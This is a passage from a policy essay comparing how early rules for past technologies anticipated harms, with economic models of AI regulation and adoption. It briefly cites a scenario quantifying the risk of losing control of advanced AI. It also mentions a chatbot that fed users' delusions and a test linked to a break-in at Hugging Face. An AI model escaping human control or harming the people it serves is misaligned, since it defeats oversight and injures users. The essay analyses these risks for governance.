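The Communications Decency Act began as a bill against pornography. Senator James Exon introduced it in February 1995 to make it a crime to knowingly send indecent material to minors, according to the digital rights group EFF. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden added an amendment in response to a New York court ruling that held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's allegedly defamatory post. The court reasoned that Prodigy acted as a publisher because it removed some messages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*. Under that reasoning, a service might have been safer in court if it didn't check posts at all.

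The amendment, known as Section 230, protects services from liability both when they leave up other people's posts and when they take them down. *The Origins and Original Intent of Section 230* (Cox, 2020) describes its principle as making people answer for the illegal content they create themselves. So the 1996 law reflected two forecasts. Exon expected harm to children, while Cox and Wyden expected lawsuits to discourage moderation and useful services. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down Exon's ban as a violation of free speech but left Section 230 in place.

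A different sort of misuse arrived first. In April 1995 an anonymous America Online user posted fake advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received a flood of threatening calls and complained to the company, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the liability shield protected it even after it had received his complaints. The poster was legally responsible, but nobody could identify them.

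Congress added the first substantial new exception to Section 230 in 2018, for sex trafficking. ITIF's *Overview of Section 230* (2021), from a technology policy think tank, lists it alongside federal crimes and copyright, where Section 230 never applied. Since then, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images on request. Repealing Section 230 might not restore full liability, because the constitutional right to free speech could still block some lawsuits over what platforms choose to host, though it probably protects them less than the statute does (Brannon and Holmes, *Section 230*, 2024).

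### Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

The nearest thing to an experiment is the regulation of genetically modified crops, on which Europe and the United States made opposite choices at about the same time. In 1986 the American government decided that the crops needed no new law because it believed they posed no new kind of hazard, as ITIF's *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation* describes, and left them to three existing agencies. In the same year the European Commission announced plans for dedicated rules to protect health and the environment and to let products move freely between member states, according to the Belgian Biosafety Server's *Biosafety worldwide*. The resulting 1990 directive barred the sale of any genetically modified product until it had passed an assessment, as Just Food reports.

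Farmers in the United States adopted genetically modified crops quickly. These crops accounted for 85% of soybeans and 45% of corn by 2004, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts, and for over 90% of corn, cotton and soy by April 2025, according to Kenneally and O'Farrell (2025). In Europe, food scares such as mad cow disease had shaken people's trust in regulators, and approvals stopped from the late 1990s until 2004. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that this unofficial ban broke trade rules. The crops were identical in both places, and *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* argues that the difference came largely from changes in European politics around risk.

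The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence for the harm that had worried European consumers, that foods from these crops were riskier to health than conventional ones. It did find that weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicide that many of the crops tolerate, which was a serious problem for farming. The American approach had an early failure in 2000, when a maize variety approved only for animal feed turned up in taco shells. Manufacturers had to recall the shells, though investigators did not confirm that the maize had made anybody ill.

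Europe is now easing its rules for gene-edited plants, more than thirty years after the directive. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours the technology, complains in *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* that crops engineered to tolerate herbicides or kill insects get no faster review, and that member states can still ban cultivation of some approved crops. The United States has not made a comparable change because its rules were not very cautious to begin with.

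### The answers side by side

The table uses the four families of harm where they fit. Some entries are judgements, especially for genetically modified crops, where people still argue about what counts as harm.

| Case | Harm the first rules expected | Form of the first rules | Harm that came first | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Accident: an engineered microbe escapes | Voluntary pause, then conditions on research funding | Lost benefits, from a delay of up to three years | Two to six years |
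| Medicines | Accident: poisonous products | Evidence of safety before sale | Accident, from drugs on sale and later from drugs in testing | 24 years to control testing, then 30 to speed up reviews |
| Civil nuclear power | Misuse of bomb knowledge, then accident from a large pipe break | Government monopoly, then licences | Accident from small failures and human error | About 25 years |
| Cars | Accident caused by drivers and roads | Licences, traffic laws, road design | Accident, which car design made deadlier | About 70 years |
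| Online platforms | Misuse (indecency shown to children) and lost benefits (less moderation) | Criminal ban, soon struck down, and a liability shield | Misuse: harassment and defamation by users | 22 years to the first new exception |
| Modified crops, EU | Accident: unforeseen damage to health or nature | Assessment before sale | Lost benefits and trade disputes | Over 30 years, and only in part |
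| Modified crops, US | No new kind of harm | Existing laws and agencies | Accident: resistant weeds and a crop in the wrong food | No general correction |

The first rules for earlier technologies usually identified a plausible type of harm but were worse at predicting how it would happen, such as which reactor part would fail or whether a drug would hurt people before or after it went on sale. AI rules could go wrong in the same way. California's SB 53 may have done so by covering dangerous models but excluding the kind of test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

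### Whether rules follow disasters

The 1938 drug law followed the poisoned syrup, the 1962 amendments followed thalidomide, the new emphasis on human error followed Three Mile Island, and the EU's ban on nudifiers followed the Grok scandal. Recombinant DNA is the clear counterexample, because scientists paused their own work before anybody was hurt and had federal guidelines within three years of raising the alarm. Conditions were unusually favourable because the field was small, laboratory workers would have been among the first to fall ill, and one agency paid for much of the research.

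Car crashes killed tens of thousands of people every year, but a few at a time, and lawmakers treated the toll as normal for decades. A steady harm like this may need a scandal or a campaigner before it leads to a rule. Fraud with cloned voices looks more like road deaths in this respect than like thalidomide.

A disaster also determines the timing of a law more than its content. Congress passed Kefauver's requirement that drugs must work because the proposal was ready when thalidomide made the news. It would therefore help to draft a good AI rule before the first large-scale harm.

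### Whether early caution is wasted

Recombinant DNA and European crops are the usual evidence for this lesson, but medicines are evidence against it. Congress introduced safety reviews for new drugs in 1938 in response to a different poison, more than twenty years before thalidomide came up for review in the United States. The requirement was therefore an early precaution against thalidomide, and it kept the drug out of American pharmacies while thousands of affected babies were born in countries that sold it.

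Caution about recombinant DNA also had some benefit. Grace reports that the conference improved laboratory safety when newcomers with little training in handling microbes were entering the field. Some who urged caution thought the danger unlikely but too serious to ignore, and the absence of disaster didn't prove them wrong.

The two biotechnology cases imposed very different burdens. The NIH could change its guidelines by publishing a proposal, discussing it in public and having its director decide. Changing European law on crops required agreement among politicians whose voters distrusted the products. An early precaution is much less burdensome when the people who run it can loosen it. The NIH learned this only after two years without a revision procedure. The EU AI Act resembles the crop rules more closely, because legislators had to pass an amendment to postpone its duties.

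### Whether early permission can be taken back

Section 230 is the best evidence that early regulatory choices can't easily be reversed. Nearly three decades of business and case law now depend on its protection from liability for what users post, and Congress has made only narrow changes to it. American farming has similarly reorganised around genetically modified crops.

Cars are the strongest evidence that a technology can still be regulated after it is established. Americans drove them for about seventy years with hardly any federal rules on design, and the industry was among the richest in the country. Congress still passed the safety law without a single vote against the Senate or House bill. Control came late and cost more, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts, but the companies complied and the industry survived.

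Medicines are a second exception. After 1962 the FDA reviewed thousands of products it had allowed on sale since 1938 to see whether they worked. By 1984 it had found more than 1,000 of about 3,400 ineffective. Peltzman's expert ratings implied a lower share, fewer than one new drug in ten, but he looked at new active ingredients, while the FDA's review included many combinations of old ones.

In both corrections, regulators had two advantages that they lack with platforms. They could identify every manufacturer, and old products left the market as cars wore out and patients finished their prescriptions. The change was still slow, because cars built before 1968 stayed on the road. The EU AI Act's exemption for older systems will have a similar effect.

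### What six cases can't settle

Famous cases are a biased sample. People remember Asilomar and thalidomide because something dramatic happened or conspicuously failed to happen, while few write histories of technologies whose first rules worked. Most of the evidence here is also American. The six cases aren't fully independent either, since laboratory experience with recombinant DNA gave American officials confidence about genetically engineered crops in 1986.

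Harm that a rule prevented is usually impossible to count. Thalidomide is an exception because other countries sold the drug, and the harm there showed what the FDA had avoided. There is no similar comparison for recombinant DNA because governments in several industrial countries tightened and loosened their rules roughly in parallel. Grace thinks that if engineered microbes had been dangerous, the precautions would have helped somewhat, but can't say whether they would have been enough. The weakened bacteria that scientists developed as a safeguard turned out to be hardier than the scientists had believed.

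AI differs from all six in important ways. A company can retrain a model or connect it to new tools in a week, while a pill's chemistry is the same years after its approval. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded the way a regulator can recall a car or a syrup. The NIH could threaten to withdraw grants, but the leading AI companies pay for their own research. Asilomar dealt with experiments that scientists were about to do. Grace found little sign that anyone there was preparing for dangers more than fifteen years away, so Asilomar's success is weak evidence for acting on distant forecasts.

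The largest difference between AI and these earlier technologies may be speed. The rules for recombinant DNA were corrected fastest of the six, and that took roughly five years, from the first NIH guidelines to the broad exemption of 1981. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that AI's hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate held, the ability would double more than twelve times in five years.

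## What it costs to get the order wrong

Lawmakers have usually taken years to correct their early rules, so a regulator who prepares for the wrong harm may go years without the right safeguard. The loss depends on how much damage each harm does as well as on which arrives first, so it can make sense to prepare first for the more damaging harm even if the regulator expects it second.

### One team and two harms

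Suppose a regulator has one team of specialists. The team needs two years to build a safeguard against misuse and another two to build one against accidents, and it can't work on both at once. One harm will arrive in two years and the other in four. Once it arrives, misuse does 10 units of damage a year and accidents do 30, unless the safeguard against that harm is finished, which stops it completely.

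If the team guesses the order correctly, each safeguard is ready when its harm arrives. Otherwise, the first harm goes two years without a safeguard.

| | Misuse arrives first | Accidents arrive first |
|---|---|---|
| Team starts with misuse | 0 | 60 |
| Team starts with accidents | 20 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that misuse arrives first. The expected damage is 60(1−*p*) for starting with misuse and 20*p* for starting with accidents. The two are equal when *p* is 0.75. A regulator who is 70% sure that misuse will come first should still start with accidents, because the expected damage is 14, compared with 18 for starting with misuse.

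Expert disagreement over whether the probability is 55% or 70% therefore doesn't affect the decision. At 70%, a perfect forecast would still save the regulator 14 units, but so would hiring a second team, because two teams would finish both safeguards in time whichever harm arrives first.

The example assumes that both safeguards are worth building. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can be false even if each one passes a cost-benefit test by itself. A society facing several possible catastrophes has to judge them together, and it may be right not to avert some of them.

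### Lasting harms and shared safeguards

An irreversible harm keeps causing damage after the safeguard is ready. Suppose two years without protection against misuse allow somebody to release a pathogen, and the total damage is 200 units instead of 20. The switching point then drops from 0.75 to about 0.23, so the regulator should start with misuse even if accidents are three times as likely to come first.

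Some safeguards work against both harms. A reliable way to shut down an AI agent helps whether a criminal or a software bug set it off. If one safeguard stopped both harms completely, the team should build it first, whichever harm is forecast to arrive first. A safeguard that only partly stops both can be a worse first project than a specialised one. Suppose a shared safeguard takes two years and halves the damage from both harms, after which the team builds the accident safeguard and then the misuse one. With a 70% chance that misuse comes first, the expected damage is 26 units, against 14 for starting with the accident safeguard, because the shared project delays both specialised ones by two years. The shared safeguard would have to stop nearly three quarters of the damage to be the better first project.

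The example also assumes that everybody knows how long a safeguard takes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a regulator who doesn't know. In Gan's scenario, a company working at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Safety rules can delay the company by at most 12 months before a rival might catch up. Keeping the risk of losing control of the AI to about 1% a month takes at least 17 months of safety research, even with all the company's computing power devoted to it. That fits within the 30 months available. If safety research turned out to be half as productive, it would take 34 months, and the regulator would have to give up either the limit on risk or the limit on delay.

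A rule that reserves fixed shares of computing power for safety has the opposite weakness, because it keeps development on schedule and lets the risk vary. In the same scenario, a company that does its safety research first and then resumes development can cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but its customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. All these figures rest on the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

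### How fast to adopt a technology with unknown harms

Regulators often can't list the harms to prepare for, and have to decide how quickly to allow adoption of the technology while they learn what the harms are. Economists who have modelled this choice give conflicting advice.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can adopt a more productive technology one industry at a time. The technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some industries that adopt it won't be able to switch back. People learn about the danger by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the paper's numerical example, people start out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and after 20 years without one they put the chance at about 8%.

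The best policy in that example is to begin with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and take about 40 years to reach all of them. If the new technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because in the model a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little when most of the gains lie far in the future. When the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more widely. Without intervention, companies in the main model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

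The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only when people use AI, and that wider use makes it more likely to show up. Suppose AI brings benefits worth 1 unit in each of two periods, has a 30% chance of being harmful, and does 4 units of damage per period if it is. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 units on average. But use reveals whether it is harmful, and there is a 70% chance that it is harmless and brings another unit of benefit in the second period. If a future unit is worth 0.9 today, that chance is worth 0.63, which outweighs the first-period loss.

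Adopting AI to learn about its harms is worthwhile only because people can stop after bad news. Gans finds that if they can't stop, an optimistic regulator should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want a small trial. If laboratory tests could reveal the harms, nobody would need to adopt AI to learn about them.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) adds disagreement between developers and the rest of society about how much damage a product will do. Suppose a product would earn its developer $5 million, society expects it to do $10 million of damage, and the developer expects $1 million. Even if the developer must pay for the actual damage, it will release the product because it expects to pay only $1 million. A tax fixed in advance could correct this only if the regulator knew what the developer privately believed, and a tax based on stated beliefs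 would reward developers for overstating the damage they expect.

One proposal is to approve releases in two stages. The regulator sets the size of a limited trial, then uses the results to allow a full release or order a withdrawal. Britain's financial regulator has run trials of this kind since 2015, and more than 50 other financial regulators have copied it. The approach depends on the developer being able to withdraw a product after its trial, but a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

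Approval requirements can also lock in a technology too early. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, note that by 1962 America's Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven" reactor designs. The industry settled on light water reactors, although experts at the time didn't consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency.

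*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) assumes that people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and that nobody can scale it back down. It proposes capping how much a company may scale up in each period, with the regulator resetting the cap as evidence arrives. A company that privately learns of a danger can still go slower than the cap. This policy gives the best worst-case result across everything a company might know or want, but the regulator has to be able to measure scale and enforce the cap.

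### Option value on both sides

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that a regulator benefits from holding back a new AI law because it can still pass one later, when evidence will show which law is needed. Meanwhile, consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination law cover much of the gap. Rinehart accepts that waiting leaves companies uncertain about their obligations, but thinks a hasty law could leave them worse off.

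Environmental economics has an older version of this idea, which can support either waiting or acting early. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that a rule can impose costs that nobody recovers, such as scrapped machinery, which is a reason to wait. Pollution can also do permanent damage, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

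Pindyck's simplest formula shows how strong the case for waiting can be. It assumes that the rule is permanent, that its cost can't be recovered, and that the harm's estimated cost rises and falls at random. With a 4% discount rate and typical swings of 20% a year, the regulator should wait until the harm's estimated cost is twice the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit test would favour the rule.

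This result applies much less to a rule that is cheap to drop. A company that stops filing incident reports after a repeal has lost little, while one that has redesigned its products can't get the money back. The option-value argument is therefore a good reason to delay expensive redesigns but not reporting. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that in environmental studies the unrecoverable cost of a policy often outweighs the irreversible damage, so Rinehart's side of the argument deserves weight. Those studies don't settle the question for a harm such as an engineered pandemic.

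A government that waits to regulate so it can keep its choice of rules open may also lose the ability to enforce any of them. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists developments that could make AI hard to restrain even if governments agreed that they should. Chips are spreading to smaller countries, researchers are publishing efficient ways to train models across scattered computers, and companies are racing to automate AI research.

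*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of acting early often only adds up. A fault that doubles in reach every month is 4,096 times as large after a year, but a monthly safety test with a fixed price costs 12 times as much over a year as it does in one month. This difference matters for faults that spread between connected power grids or hospitals. The argument is weaker for hiring software, where errors mostly add up one applicant at a time.

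### Why the advice differs

Most of the disagreement comes from two assumptions, namely where evidence of harm comes from and what nobody can undo.

| Work | How people learn about the harm | What they can't undo | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Adoption, in some industries | Adopt slowly, then faster |
| Gans | By using AI | Nothing, in the case for speed | Adopt quickly and stop if harm appears |
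| Guerreiro and colleagues | By limited trials | Nothing | Run a trial, then release or withdraw |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | By using it and by waiting | Scaling up | Set an adjustable speed limit |
| Pindyck | By waiting | The rule's cost and some of the damage | Compare the two losses |
| Rinehart | By seeing where problems arise | A hasty rule, in practice | Hold off and use existing law |

A regulator can therefore pick the economic model that suits each harm. A chatbot that feeds delusions fits Gans's assumptions fairly well. Testers missed much of the problem before release, and the company can change the product for everybody overnight, though this doesn't help people it has already hurt. A pathogen made with the help of a downloaded AI model fits the case for caution, because neither the pathogen nor the AI model can be recalled.

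Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning fits AI badly in one respect. They assume the danger is a fixed property of the technology, so years without harm are reassuring. But AI models change every few months, and a year without harm from one model is weak evidence about a stronger successor.

Concentration of power is the hardest case because a trial with a thousand users can't show what happens when a whole economy depends on three suppliers. Gans makes a similar point about laboratory tests, which can catch a product's direct effects but may miss those that appear only after everyone has adjusted to it. People would learn about concentration only through wide use, and by then it may be too late to reverse.

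### Rules that depend less on the forecast

Governments can also choose rules that would work tolerably well under several orders of events. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend lavishly on expertise, secure testing and information about advanced models. Building this capacity takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be late. In the worked example, this amounts to paying for the second team. The proposal doesn't require knowing which harm comes first, but it still needs a forecast, since the spending is justified only if AI might become as important as the Industrial Revolution.

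One such design is the capability trigger, like the one behind Anthropic's extra protections for Claude Opus 4. A law that uses one needs a measure officials can check, and that measure can go out of date. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock say this threshold would have been more or less obsolete within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its leading reasoning system. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but a fixed threshold can still become outdated. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, and they accept that voters have less control over agencies than over legislators.

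Incident reporting lets regulators respond to whatever happens, provided somebody has to act on the reports. In American aviation, for example, accident investigators can't change the rules themselves, but the Department of Transportation must answer their recommendations within 90 days.

A regulator can still respond too late. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the model could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first. A duty to revise therefore needs a default, such as suspending a product while the regulator decides. Reporting duties can also disappear. Winter and Bullock describe a proposed federal rule that would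 have made about five AI companies send the government an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

An expiry date ends a rule unless lawmakers renew it, so a mistaken forecast does less lasting damage. It also weakens Pindyck's reason for waiting, because the rule is no longer permanent. In 2019 California banned facial recognition in police body cameras for three years, and the ban lapsed at the start of 2023. But a useful rule can also lapse by accident. A federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists ran on temporary authority, and Congress let it expire in July 2023 even though the House had voted almost unanimously to extend it. For irreversible harms, lawmakers could instead set a date for a compulsory review and keep the rule in force until they finish the review.

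Liability law, like consumer protection law, doesn't require a list of harms. Bryan and Teodoridis generally prefer liability to bans when a technology's path is uncertain, and would restrict developers in advance only for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms. But liability can deter too much. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to extend product liability.

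Liability for results can also deter too little, because a company can't pay more than it has. A start-up worth $10 million has the same amount to lose from a $10 million accident as from a $10 billion one. In 1957, Congress set a similar limit by law when it capped what companies would owe after a nuclear power accident. Another flaw is that a rule based only on outcomes can punish bad luck. Gillis and colleagues describe this problem in lending, where defaults depend on the economy as well as on the lender's algorithm.

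General resilience helps whatever the cause of a shock. A hospital that can work on paper for a day is equally prepared for a hack or a faulty update. Gans's model also implies that when people learn about AI's dangers by using it and can reverse its adoption, investing in ways to limit harm reduces the need to adopt AI early just to discover those dangers.

Resilience declines when supplies aren't replaced, as happened with America's Strategic National Stockpile, which holds medical supplies for natural and deliberate emergencies. It sent out about 85 million N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and the government never fully replaced them. When COVID-19 arrived, about 12 million were left. Paper records and spare masks also don't reduce three companies' control of a market, which requires separate measures such as competition law.
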